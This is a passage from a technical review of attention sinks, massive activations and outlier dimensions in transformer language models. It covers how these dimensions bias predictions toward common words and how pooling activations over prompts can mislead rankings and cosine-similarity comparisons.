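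This is good evidence that sinks substitute for a gate. It doesn't distinguish between doing nothing and limiting mixing, because a closed gate does both.

The team also varied the size of the heads while holding the total size of all heads constant. Going from 512 heads with 8 dimensions each to 16 heads with 256 dimensions each raised the sink ratio from 11.0 to 52.1 per cent. This fits the geometric explanation, because larger heads have more room to separate the sink's key from ordinary keys. But perplexity also improved from 10.7 to 10.1, and better-trained models tend to have more sinks in these experiments, so the geometry may not be the only reason.

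### Outlier-driven rescaling

Qiu and colleagues explain both attention sinks and residual sinks (dimensions that are large at most tokens) as what they call *outlier-driven rescaling*, in which an outlier causes a normalization to scale down everything else.

In softmax, let Z be the sum of the exponentiated logits of ordinary tokens and s the logit of the sink. The ordinary tokens then share

Z / (Z + eˢ)

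of the attention, so a higher s weakens all of them without changing their relative weights. RMSNorm allows a similar effect between dimensions. Take a vector with 4,096 entries of 0.5, which normalization turns into entries of 1. If one entry grows to 32, the others come out at 0.71, and if it grows to 100, they come out at 0.30. By adjusting one dimension, a model can control the strength of all the others.

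Under this theory, the outlier itself should contribute little to the result. Two observations fit this prediction. Sink tokens have short value vectors, and residual sinks have very small learned scale factors, which reduce the large entry right after it has affected the other entries.

The team also tested whether models can train without outliers. Training diverged when they capped the residual stream at 100. With a cap of 1,000, training finished, but the loss was 0.006 higher than the baseline's. With gated attention, even a cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. A model therefore seems to need the outliers much less when it has another way to rescale attention.

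Two further designs do something similar for normalization. *PreAffine* multiplies the vector by learned weights before RMSNorm, so a moderate value can become large just for the normalization. *GatedNorm* adds a small gate after RMSNorm that scales the result directly. In a model with gated attention, PreAffine lowered the largest activation from 2,800 to 640 and improved the loss by 0.003, while GatedNorm lowered the activation to 430 and improved the loss by 0.006. These loss differences are small enough for random variation between runs to matter. The benefit looks clearer in a mixture-of-experts model with about 24 billion parameters, where GatedNorm raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 54.8.

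The theory explains why a model might keep large dimensions even without attention sinks, which the other accounts in this section don't address. But Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't investigated why models need to rescale. Their results also disagree with those of Sun, Canziani and colleagues on how much gated attention alone reduces the largest activation. It fell only from 6,000 to 2,800 in Qiu and colleagues' standard 2-billion-parameter model, but from 3,818 to 202 in the 7-billion-parameter model that Sun, Canziani and colleagues used. Qiu and colleagues attribute most of what remained in their model to residual sinks.

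### The sink token's value vector

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) argues that attention sinks and massive activations play complementary roles in preventing over-mixing. Attention sinks draw attention away from ordinary tokens, which limits mixing among them, while massive activations limit mixing between those tokens and the sink token.

The first role makes the second necessary. If most heads send most of their attention to one token, they would normally add a large share of that token's value vector to every other token. A massive activation could prevent this by making the token's normalized vector nearly the same whatever the first word of the prompt is. The value matrix then only has to map that one vector to something close to zero.

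The paper's intervention supports this interpretation. When massive activations were fully suppressed, removing the sink token's value vector was enough to bring attention sinks back. This suggests that massive activations are useful more for making attention to the sink token harmless than for attracting it. The result also fits the experiment by Gu and colleagues in which a learned key with a value of zero worked well as a sink.

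The paper also claims that gates, explicit biases and normalization changes can remove massive activations while largely preserving sinks. Results from Sun, Canziani and colleagues support this for normalization changes, but in their experiments context-dependent gates for each head or channel removed nearly all sinks as well. The two papers may cover different kinds of gate.

### A split residual stream

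Vemula tested whether massive activations arise because the residual stream serves two conflicting purposes. It is a working memory that blocks can overwrite, but it must also hold the information from which the model predicts the next token. If this conflict is the cause, a model with a separate place for its final answer shouldn't develop the outliers there.

The design, called Ledger Residuals, has a scratch stream that blocks can write to and erase from, and a protected stream that they can only add to. By the end of training, the model makes its predictions from the protected stream alone. Vemula trained models with 160 million and 290 million parameters and looked for the most prominent dimension. The *ratio* in the table is that dimension's average magnitude divided by the median dimension's. *Start-token concentration* is the magnitude at the first token divided by the average over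 all tokens.

| 290M model and stream | Ratio | Start-token concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard with query–key normalization | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Ledger, protected stream | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Ledger, protected stream, stronger sparsity penalty | 6.3 | 4.69 |
| Ledger, scratch stream | 17.8 | 2.63 |

The protected stream developed an outlier in dimension 22, which was larger at the first token than elsewhere. Penalizing additions to the stream six times as strongly increased this concentration. All models of the same size had similar perplexity. Vemula concludes that models rebuild massive activations wherever they read their answer from, and that this favors the view that the activations have a function.

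The data don't fully support the conclusion. In the standard model, the most prominent dimension has a start-token concentration of 1.01, so it is about as large at an average token as at the first. This pattern fits an outlier dimension rather than a massive activation. A concentration of 3 or 4 is also modest compared with LLaMA2-7B, where the value at the first token is thousands of times larger than at most other tokens.

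Copying could explain the outlier in the protected stream too. Everything in that stream comes from the scratch stream through a learned map that starts out as the identity, which copies each dimension unchanged. Dimension 22 is the most prominent in both streams. The blocks also still compute attention mainly using the scratch stream, so any need they had for a sink remained. Vemula used only one training run per design and leaves open what the function might be. The experiment is evidence that a separate output stream doesn't remove recurring dimensions, but it provides little evidence about attention sinks, which Vemula didn't measure.

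### Gates and learned sinks in released models

Developers have already built two of these alternatives into large models. Qwen3-Next has gated attention. GPT-OSS adds a learned number b for each head to the softmax, so that a token with logit zⱼ receives the weight

exp(zⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(zᵢ))

and the weights of the real tokens sum to less than 1. Softmax-1 is the special case b = 0. The learned term acts like a sink with a value vector of zero, and no token has to produce its key.

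Qiu and colleagues compared these models with two that use ordinary softmax attention, running the same texts through all four.

| Model | Attention sink at real tokens | Massive activations | Dimensions large at most tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Strong | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-Next (gated attention) | Weaker | None prominent | Yes |
| GPT-OSS (learned sinks) | Largely removed | No | Yes |

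The first two columns of findings change together, as expected from the training experiments with gates and explicit biases. The last column doesn't change, which agrees with the team's controlled experiments with linear attention.

Dimension 1572 would therefore still rank first in a list of Qwen3-Next's top dimensions across prompts. Determining whether a model has attention sinks requires measuring its attention weights.

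## What do dimensions that are large on most tokens do?

In the last layer of several language models, dimensions that are large on most tokens raise the scores of common words such as "the", whatever the prompt is about. Removing these dimensions makes the models much less accurate, even though the dimensions' values carry little information about the text. In earlier layers, such dimensions may mainly help normalization scale down the others, as Qiu and colleagues argue. Some are instead related to a token's position. After fine-tuning, a single dimension can be enough to classify sentences almost as well as the whole model.

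### Removing last-layer outliers

The evidence on common words comes mainly from Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, the published version of *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*. They ran eight models on 50,000 text fragments and compared each model's top prediction after a fragment with the first token of the next word. They repeated this with the last layer's outlier dimensions (those whose median magnitude is in the layer's top 1 per cent) set to zero, and then with all the layer's other dimensions set to zero instead.

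| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy: intact / outliers zeroed / only outliers kept | Distinct tokens predicted: intact / outliers zeroed / only outliers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12b | 36 | 43.0% / 34.3% / 4.7% | 7,504 / 11,116 / 195 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% / 41.9% / 1.7% | 6,334 / 7,098 / 712 |
| Llama-8B | 12 | 49.2% / 41.8% / 1.2% | 8,034 / 12,030 / 150 |
| OLMo2-13B | 24 | 52.1% / 41.0% / 7.4% | 8,317 / 13,320 / 655 |
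| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% / 32.2% / 1.3% | 8,171 / 11,233 / 710 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% / 42.5% / 0.0% | 7,911 / 9,026 / 85 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% / 48.0% / 0.1% | 8,229 / 8,539 / 79 |
| Stable-12B | 23 | 49.4% / 30.2% / 0.0% | 8,029 / 1,821 / 96 |

Zeroing Pythia-12b's 36 outlier dimensions, out of 5,120, lowered its accuracy by almost nine percentage points and made it predict a wider range of tokens. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed any model's accuracy by more than 0.1 points. With only the 36 outliers kept, Pythia-12b predicted just 195 different tokens, including "the" for 15,272 fragments and "a" for 5,015. These two words are the right answer for 7.5 per cent of the fragments, which probably explains how the model was still right 4.7 per cent of the time. With 36 random dimensions kept instead, it predicted about 7,250 different tokens and was almost always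 wrong.

The team also plotted, on logarithmic scales, how often Pythia-12b predicts each token against how common the token is. A slope of 1 would mean the model predicts tokens in proportion to their frequency. The slope was 1.35 for the intact model and 0.74 without the outliers, so removing them changed the model from predicting common tokens too often to predicting them too rarely.

### How a constant favors common words

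To score a token t, the model multiplies its final vector c by that token's row u of the unembedding matrix:

logit(t) = Σ cᵢ uₜᵢ

where the sum runs over all dimensions i. If an outlier dimension has nearly the same value in every context, its term in this sum is a nearly fixed bonus for each token. The bonus differs between tokens only because their weights uₜᵢ differ. Macocco and colleagues found that these weights correlate with token frequency much more strongly in many outlier dimensions than in ordinary ones. Some of the correlations are negative, but a negative activation would still turn such weights into a bonus for common words.

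Softmax exponentiates the logits, so adding a bonus of b to a token's logit multiplies its odds by eᵇ. The bonus works like a prior in probability theory, which gives the odds before any specific evidence multiplies them.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a model has one outlier dimension with the value 30 and only two tokens to choose from. If the dimension's weight is 0.2 for "the" and 0.03 for "States", it adds 6.0 to the logit for "the" and 0.9 to the logit for "States".

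| Context | Token | From the outlier | From other dimensions | Logit | Probability | Probability with the outlier zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | "the" | 6.0 | 3 | 9.0 | 98% | 27% |
| Uninformative | "States" | 0.9 | 4 | 4.9 | 2% | 73% |
| After "the United" | "the" | 6.0 | 2 | 8.0 | 0.7% | under 0.01% |
| After "the United" | "States" | 0.9 | 12 | 12.9 | 99.3% | over 99.99% |

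Zeroing the outlier dimension changes the prediction only where the context does little to determine the next token. Zeroing it would make a model less accurate and its predictions more varied, as in Pythia-12b.

Pythia-12b's outliers give common words the bonus even when the model predicts a less common word. The team looked at tokens that the model predicts equally often with and without its outliers, such as "States". In contexts where the model predicted "States", the outliers added about 5 to the logit of "the", which multiplies its odds by about 150. They add roughly as much when the model predicts a common word. The model still predicted "States" because the other 5,084 dimensions added even more to that token's logit. The pattern was similar in the other models whose outliers favor common tokens.

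The outlier values vary somewhat with how common the predicted token is, but not enough to remove the preference for common words when a rarer word fits the context better.

These outliers seem to work differently from the residual sinks that Qiu and colleagues describe, whose learned scale factors can be very small. In Pythia-12b's final normalization, many of the largest scale factors and 20 of the 39 largest bias entries belong to outlier dimensions. Outliers that favor common words must reach the unembedding to have that effect, whereas a residual sink can rescale the other dimensions even if its own value disappears after normalization.

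### The same prior in a bias vector

GPT-2 can favor common words without any large activation, because its final LayerNorm adds a learned bias vector that is the same at every position. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues computed how much this vector adds to each token's logit in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023). In GPT-2 small, the amount added had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the token's frequency in the training data.

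They also measured the KL divergence between the model's average predictions and word frequencies, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Removing the bias vector raised it from 0.14 to 0.83 in GPT-2 small, but only from 0.14 to 0.17 in the two largest versions. The larger models therefore seem to get most of their frequency information elsewhere. Models such as Llama and Mistral use RMSNorm, which has no bias vector, so they need another source for such a constant. A nearly constant activation can provide it.

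Fine-tuning can update the prior. After Kobayashi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on abstracts of machine learning papers, the prior's correlation with word frequencies in those abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62.

Models also learn to favor common words before most of their outlier dimensions appear. At step 500 of training, Pythia-12b has one outlier dimension, but it predicts only 667 different tokens and chooses words such as "the", "and" and "of" too often. By step 4,000 it has 38 outliers, and Macocco and colleagues found that zeroing them lowers accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. The drop grows to 5.4 points at step 64,000 and 8.7 points at the end of training. Only 9 of the 22 outliers at step 16,000 are still outliers in the finished model, so the preference for common words seems to move between dimensions during training.

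### Three models that behave differently

Setting the outlier dimensions to zero hardly changes OPT-13B and Gemma-9B. These dimensions are large, but their contributions to the logits of the favored tokens add up to almost zero. When all other dimensions are removed instead, OPT-13B predicts "I" for 46,181 of the 50,000 fragments, presumably because even a tiny preference decides the prediction when no other dimensions affect the logits.

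Macocco and colleagues suggest that these dimensions might function more like massive activations in attention sinks. No attention block reads the last layer's output, so the values would have to be left over from earlier layers. That is plausible because in these two models, unlike the others, the last layer doesn't have many more outliers than the layers before it. They are also the only two that use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Sharing the matrix might limit a model's ability to link unembedding weights to frequency, but two models are too few to tell.

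Stable-12B changes in the opposite direction. Zeroing its outliers lowers accuracy by 19 points, the largest drop of all, and reduces the number of different predicted tokens from 8,029 to 1,821. The slope between predictions and frequency rises from 1.27 to 1.72, so the model relies more on common tokens. With only the outliers kept, the median surprisal of the correct token (the negative logarithm of its probability) is 27.8, compared with 11.4 for a random guess, so these dimensions push strongly towards wrong tokens when they act alone. The paper doesn't explain this model's behaviour. The other dimensions may have learned to compensate for the outliers, in which case zeroing the outliers would leave an uncorrected push in the other direction.

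### Why BERT predicts more common words after removal

An earlier experiment on BERT, a model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, had the opposite result to the one in Pythia-12b. *BERT Busters* (2021) had found that disabling a few outlier dimensions badly disrupts such models, although this changes less than 0.0001 per cent of their parameters. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) repeated the test on BERT-base, whose outliers are dimensions 308 and 381. With both disabled, the model's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 84.5 to 58.4 per cent. Disabling two random dimensions made no difference.

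The team then hid 15 per cent of the tokens in 200,000 Wikipedia sentences and had BERT predict them. Without its outliers, BERT predicted more tokens that were common in its training data and fewer rare ones.

Where the two teams intervened is a likelier reason for the reversal than the differences in model type and outlier criteria that Macocco and colleagues point to. Neither of those differences explains why the direction would reverse, and Stable-12B shows that a model of the GPT type can behave like BERT in this respect. Macocco and colleagues changed the last layer's values, which only the unembedding uses. Puccetti and colleagues set a normalization scale and bias to zero in all 12 layers, so every later layer worked with altered input. This removed an attention pattern found in many heads of the intact model, in which most tokens attend to the same special tokens or punctuation marks.

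BERT's frequency prior seems to have remained after Puccetti and colleagues' intervention. They disabled 24 parameters per dimension, exactly one scale and one bias for each of the 12 layers, which leaves the normalization in the prediction head untouched. Kobayashi and colleagues traced much of the prior to a bias vector in this head, which follows the last layer. Removing the vector from BERT-base raised the KL divergence from word frequencies from 0.20 to 0.39. The vectors to which the head adds the bias were nearly perpendicular to it, with an average absolute cosine of 0.08.

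The BERT experiment may therefore have damaged the model's use of context while leaving its prior in place, which should make it predict common words more often. The Pythia experiment removed the prior but not the use of context, so the model should predict common words less often. This explanation combines separate experiments on slightly different versions of BERT. Zeroing the same dimensions in one model, once in all layers and once in only the last, could test it.

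The two papers also measure different frequencies. Puccetti and colleagues correlated outlier values with how common the *input* token is. For dimension 381, this correlation is strongest in layers 4 to 6, where removing the dimension also does the most harm. For dimension 308, the correlation is strong in the first layers, but removing the dimension hurts masked-word prediction most near the last layer. BERT's outliers therefore vary with the text, but this variation may reflect little more than how common a token is.

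To test whether skewed word frequencies cause the outliers, the team trained small BERT models on ordinary and altered text. In the model trained on ordinary sentences, removing the most harmful outlier lowered accuracy from 79.6 to 66.9 per cent. For another model, the team replaced many occurrences of common tokens in the training text with rare ones. Removing that model's most harmful outlier lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points, from 76.8 to 74.4 per cent. The smaller drop supports a role for frequency, but the model trained on altered text was also worse to begin with, and the team acknowledge that this could explain part of the difference.

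### Position and punctuation

BERT and RoBERTa add a learned position embedding to each token's vector at the input. In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) traced outlier dimensions to these embeddings. In RoBERTa-base, dimension 588 has the largest value in every token vector they examined, and dimension 77 has the smallest in 88 per cent of them. Dimension 588 is also the largest entry in 99.8 per cent of the position embeddings from the fourth position onwards. Puccetti and colleagues identify the same two dimensions.

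A dimension that is large at nearly every position may not help distinguish one position from another. Luo and colleagues tested this by training a linear classifier to predict a token's position from its vector. They measured a dimension's contribution as the size of its value times the classifier's weight, and dimension 588 contributed the most in every layer. But their classifier had no bias term, so a large constant dimension could have served as one and scored highly without containing any information about position.

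They also trained RoBERTa from scratch with and without position embeddings, and only the model with position embeddings developed outlier dimensions. However, the model without them couldn't use word order, and its perplexity was 354, compared with 4.3 for the other. It may have no outliers because it learned so little. Llama models develop outlier dimensions without a position vector in the residual stream, so position embeddings can't be a general requirement.

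Timkey and van Schijndel studied rogue dimensions, which dominate cosine similarity and also reflect position and punctuation. To test whether these dimensions matter for predictions, they set dimensions to zero one at a time in the last four layers. The rogue dimensions affected predictions less than their influence on cosine similarity would suggest, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer.

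### Dimensions that hold an answer after fine-tuning

Large dimensions can also come to contain specific information about the input. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight models on five tasks that each had two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive. For each model, they took the dimension with the highest variance across sentences and classified every sentence by whether the dimension's value was above or below a threshold fitted on training data.

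With this one number per sentence, GPT-2 classified 91.7 per cent of the reviews correctly, compared with 91.8 per cent for the full model. Averaged over the five tasks, its accuracy was 79.7 per cent with one dimension and 81.9 per cent with all of them. BERT's average dropped much more, from 83.6 per cent with all dimensions to 69.4 per cent with one. But the highest-variance dimension isn't always the best choice. On a task about whether a sentence answers a question, BERT's fifth-largest outlier came within 0.6 per cent of the full model's accuracy. With a single dimension, Pythia-410M lost no accuracy on that task but fell from 72 to 48 per cent on another, which is no better than guessing.

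These results show that large dimensions can be informative, but not that GPT-2's largest dimension encoded sentiment before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the weights to separate two answers, and it may use a dimension that already varies a lot. Rudman and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised the variance of GPT-2's outlier dimensions and lowered their means, so they became less like constants. Mostly the same dimensions were outliers afterwards, and GPT-2's three largest were still its three largest.

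Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 appears to make little use of this variation. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports that two directions account for 90 per cent of the variance in GPT-2 small's activations. When the paper removes all variation along them but keeps their averages, the model predicts a Wikipedia passage as well as before. A dimension can therefore matter for next-token prediction mainly through its average, and become informative about a task after fine-tuning.

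### One mean direction

If many outlier dimensions are nearly constant, most of their size should show up in the average activation vector. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, using Qwen3-0.6B at 10,000 and 170,000 training steps. They collected the vectors of many tokens as rows of a matrix and split it into three parts: a matrix with the average vector in every row, which makes it "rank-one"; the strongest 1 per cent of directions in what was left; and the remainder.

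They then selected the top 0.1 per cent of entries by magnitude and computed how much of each squared value the average accounts for. If an entry is 10 and its dimension averages 9, the share is 81/100, or 81 per cent. In the shallow layers, the average was already the main source of these extreme values at 10,000 steps. In the deeper layers, other strong directions still contributed a lot at that point, but the average contributed more than they did by 170,000 steps. In the input to one late feed-forward block, nearly all tokens had components with the same sign along the average vector. That vector had a cosine of about 0.99 with the strongest direction in the data.

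This result applies to outlier dimensions that are large and nearly constant, but not to massive activations. If a dimension has the value 2,557 at one token in 4,096 and zero elsewhere, its average is about 0.6, and the square of that average is less than a millionth of the squared value at that token. On ten-token prompts, the share would still be 1 per cent. The result also gives massive activations almost no weight because it selects the top 0.1 per cent of entries. For a text of 4,096 tokens in LLaMA2-7B, that would be about 16,800 entries, of which at most four would be massive activations. Dimensions whose values vary widely around zero would mostly fall into the second part of the split.

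Cao and colleagues suggest that the average starts in the embedding table, where common tokens dominate, and that attention and feed-forward blocks then strengthen it and the residual stream carries it forward. In their measurements, the average made up a larger share of the output than of the input for both attention's softmax and SwiGLU.

They also trained models with 4-bit numbers and handled the average separately, so that it no longer widened the range those bits had to cover. Relative to 16-bit training, this reduced the excess loss from 2.70 to 1.19 per cent in Qwen3-0.6B and from 1.03 to 0.81 per cent in a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. The improvement supports the claim that the average causes many of the extreme values, at least in the smaller model. The experiment doesn't test whether a model needs the average to make good predictions, because the method removes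 it only for the rounding step and still includes it in the computation.

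## How can pooling over prompts mislead?

The average activation vector, which Cao and colleagues found accounts for many extreme values, also determines much of a pooled ranking. Averaging over prompts preserves what they share and cancels their differences. A dimension can therefore rank first because it is the same for every prompt, while the dimensions that distinguish the prompts can rank thousands of places lower. Comparing groups of prompts avoids much of this problem, but a very large dimension can still distort a raw comparison.

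### Mean and deviation

The value of dimension j for prompt p is

xⱼ(p) = μⱼ + δⱼ(p)

where μⱼ is the average over all prompts and δⱼ(p) is this prompt's deviation from it. The value can come from a fixed token or from an average over the prompt's tokens. Subtracting one prompt's value from another's removes μⱼ, so whatever distinguishes the two prompts lies in the deviations. But the deviations average to zero by definition, which means that a ranking by mean depends only on μⱼ. Adding prompts makes such a ranking more stable because it improves the estimate of μⱼ, and the deviations still play no part in it.

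Rankings by squared size have nearly the same problem, because

mean of xⱼ² = μⱼ² + variance of xⱼ

The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B has a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, so the squared mean makes up 99.7 per cent of its mean square.

Counting values above a threshold doesn't help much either. Cao and colleagues found that activations are much closer to Gaussian once the mean is removed. Suppose a dimension's deviations from its mean are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. If the mean is 0, the dimension's magnitude exceeds 6 at about two tokens in a billion. If the mean is 4, it exceeds 6 at 2.3 per cent of tokens, even though the standard deviation is the same.

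### Three dimensions in ten-token prompts

Suppose we have two equally large groups of prompts, A and B, and each prompt has ten tokens. In every prompt, dimension M is 2,557 at the first token and 0.2 at the other nine, and dimension O is 8 at every token. Dimension F is 3 at two tokens of each prompt in group A and 0 at all other tokens in both groups, so it is the only one of the three that distinguishes the groups.

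| Statistic | M | O | F | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 255.9 | 8 | 0.3 | M |
| Maximum | 2,557 | 8 | 3 | M |
| Standard deviation over all tokens | 767 | 0 | 0.9 | M |
| Median | 0.2 | 8 | 0 | O |
| Mean in A minus mean in B | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | F |

Only the difference between the groups finds F. The standard deviation fails because M varies between tokens but not between prompts.

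### When the raw difference fails

In a real model, M would vary a little. Sun, Chen and colleagues measured the standard deviation of 141 on sequences without a beginning-of-sequence token, so the first token differed from one sequence to the next. Averaging over ten tokens reduces 141 to 14.1 per prompt. With 100 prompts in each group, the difference between M's two group means has a standard error of

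√(14.1²/100 + 14.1²/100) ≈ 2.0

which is more than three times F's difference of 0.6. Purely by chance, M would rank above F about three times in four. Reducing the standard error to 0.3, half of F's difference, would take about 4,400 prompts per group.

One fix is to drop the first token. M is then 0.2 everywhere, so its difference is zero. F's difference rises to 0.67 if neither of its two active tokens comes first. The other fix is to standardize each dimension by subtracting its mean across prompts and dividing by its standard deviation. M's typical difference then becomes 2.0/14.1, or 0.14, and F's becomes 0.6/0.3, or 2.0.

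Standardizing has its own weaknesses. A dimension like O has a standard deviation of almost zero, and dividing by it can turn rounding errors into large scores. Standardizing also puts thousands of uninformative dimensions on the same scale as F. With 100 prompts per group and 4,096 dimensions, the largest standardized difference expected by chance is about 0.5, so a feature weaker than F would need a second test on new prompts.

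Standardizing also doesn't correct for differences in length. If group B's prompts have twelve tokens instead of ten, M's mean is 255.9 in group A and 213.3 in group B. This difference of 42.6 is 71 times the difference for F, and adding more prompts won't reduce it. After standardizing, M still scores about 1.7, close to F's 2.0. Dropping the first token removes the problem.

Prompt length can reverse a conclusion. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) compared how CodeLlama-7B represents the same 164 programming problems in different languages. With vectors averaged over tokens, Python looked like a hub that resembles the other languages. With CKA, a similarity measure that the paper applied to all the token vectors without averaging, Python looked like an outlier, and the relation between similarity and length changed sign. Length affects averaged vectors in several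 ways, so massive activations may not be the cause.

Dropping the first token isn't enough in models with large values at every token, such as the Gemma 3 family. A few unusual samples can also distort a comparison. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) found that, in Gemma 3 27B, a small set of samples had activation differences about ten times as large as the rest, enough to dominate an average.

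### Identical prefixes give identical activations

Some recurrence follows from the architecture alone. In a causal model, if two prompts share their first k tokens, their residual vectors at positions 1 to k are identical after every block, whatever tokens follow.

At the input, each vector depends only on the token and, in some models, on its position, so the first k vectors are the same for both prompts. Now suppose they are still the same when they reach some later block. Normalization and feed-forward blocks process each vector separately, so equal inputs give equal outputs. At a position i no greater than k, an attention block outputs

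Σⱼ pᵢⱼ vⱼ, summed over j ≤ i

for each head, where vⱼ is the value vector at position j and pᵢⱼ the attention weight. The queries, keys and values behind this sum all come from positions 1 to i, where the two prompts agree, so the outputs are equal as well. Adding equal outputs to equal vectors leaves them equal. The same argument then applies to the next block, and so on to the last.

The proof relies on the causal mask, so it doesn't apply to BERT, where the first token can attend to the whole text. In practice, running the same prefix in batches of different sizes can cause tiny rounding differences.

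Tables in *Embracing Anisotropy* happen to illustrate the result. They list the tokens with the highest values, averaged over layers, in each of several dimensions of Gemma-2-2b-it as it processed multiple-choice questions. Every prompt begins with "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about high school", followed by the subject, a fixed instruction and the question.

| Dimension | Token | Biology: respiration | Biology: lipids | Mathematics: probability |
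|---|---|---|---|---|
| 334 | Beginning of sequence | 2,043.9 | 2,043.9 | 2,043.9 |
| 334 | "The" (first word) | 325.6 | 325.6 | 325.6 |
| 334 | "school" | 131.3 | 131.3 | 131.3 |
| 334 | Name of the subject | 147.3 | 147.3 | 146.6 |
| 1645 | "must" (in the instruction) | 45.3 | 45.3 | 43.3 |
| 1645 | "Answer" (after the question) | 52.3 | 52.4 | 52.5 |

All three prompts have the same values up to the word "school". The mathematics prompt then differs, but the two biology prompts match in the instruction because their texts are still identical. Any dimension would show this pattern in the first three rows, even with a thousand prompts, so these rows are no evidence about what the prompts contain or how the model treats them. The last row is more informative because "Answer" follows three different questions, so its values could have differed widely. Their near equality suggests that dimension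 1645 hardly depends on the question at this token.

Chat models raise the same issue on a larger scale, because their templates often put the same system message before every prompt. If the shared opening has 30 tokens and the user's text has 10, three-quarters of the recorded vectors are the same for every prompt. A thousand prompts then provide only one distinct observation of each of those 30 positions. Recording from the first token that differs avoids this. Vectors at template tokens after the user's text can still differ between prompts, because those tokens can attend to that text.

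### Rogue dimensions and cosine similarity

Ranking dimensions by their contribution to the cosine similarity between tokens can also amount to ranking them by mean. Dimension i contributes uᵢvᵢ divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. For two tokens drawn independently, the expected value of uᵢvᵢ is μᵢ², where μᵢ is the mean of dimension i. Apart from the effect of the lengths, averaging this contribution over random pairs therefore ranks dimensions by their squared means.

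Timkey and van Schijndel found in 2021 that a single dimension accounted for 99.0 per cent of the expected cosine similarity between random tokens in layer 10 of XLNet, and 99.6 per cent in layer 11. In Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector, no dimension accounted for more than about 11 per cent.

A high average similarity might do little harm on its own. If the dominant dimension were constant, it would push every similarity towards 1, but the remaining dimensions would still determine which pairs are more alike. The team therefore removed the dimensions with the largest contributions and recalculated the similarities. The r² columns give the proportion of the original variation between pairs that the new similarities explain.

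| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from top dimension | Share from top three | r², one removed | r², three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| XLNet, 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 97.8% | 0.028 | 0.024 |

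GPT-2's top dimension behaves much like a constant, because most of the variation between pairs remains after it is removed. Removing two more dimensions eliminates most of that variation. In XLNet's last layer, one dimension determines both the average and nearly all of the variation, so a list of the most similar token pairs provides almost no information about the other 767 dimensions. The paper's results for removing five dimensions are identical to those for removing three in every layer of all four transformers, which looks like a mistake in the table.

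Much of the information in these dimensions is about token position. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average similarity between tokens at the start of a text is above 0.99, compared with 0.623 between tokens elsewhere.

The models' predictions depend on these dimensions much less than cosine similarity does. When Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed a rogue dimension, the predictions often changed more than when they zeroed an ordinary one, but the effect was close to zero in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.

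To see whether the other dimensions contained useful information, the team compared the models' similarity scores for 4,577 word pairs with human ratings. Standardizing each dimension made the scores match the ratings more closely in nearly every layer, except the early layers of BERT. Subtracting only the mean also helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three dimensions vary so much that they still dominate the scores.

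After standardization, the later layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers, or better. This overturned researchers' earlier conclusion that the last layers of the same models represent word meaning poorly because they specialize in the training task.

### Evidence from later models

The problem also occurs in newer models. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026), which compares Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, reports that averaging over all tokens gave a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for essentially any two words, including random pairs. Leaving out the first position fixed this. The observation comes from debugging rather than a controlled experiment, but simple arithmetic predicts it. If two ten-token prompts share the averages of M and O, and their other 4,094 dimensions are unrelated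 with a typical size of 0.2, their cosine similarity is 0.998. Removing M lowers it to 0.28, and removing both lowers it to about zero.

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) reports a broader test of 19 models that turn sentences into vectors, including Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. It measures the share of each model's total variance that lies in a single dimension. In GPT-2 that share is 41 per cent, and random pairs of sentences have an average cosine similarity of 0.996.

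The more variance one dimension had, the more other similarity measures improved on cosine, with a rank correlation of 0.86 across the models. The best alternatives compare the rank order of the vectors' entries or sum absolute rather than squared differences, which limits the influence of one huge entry.

Parupudi also removed the ten strongest directions from each model's vectors. In the nine models with concentrated variance, this raised the correlation between cosine similarity and the correct labels from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions instead barely changed the other measures' advantage. In the ten models with well-spread variance, most of them trained specifically to compare sentences, removing the top directions lowered the correlation by 0.014, presumably because those directions contained useful information.

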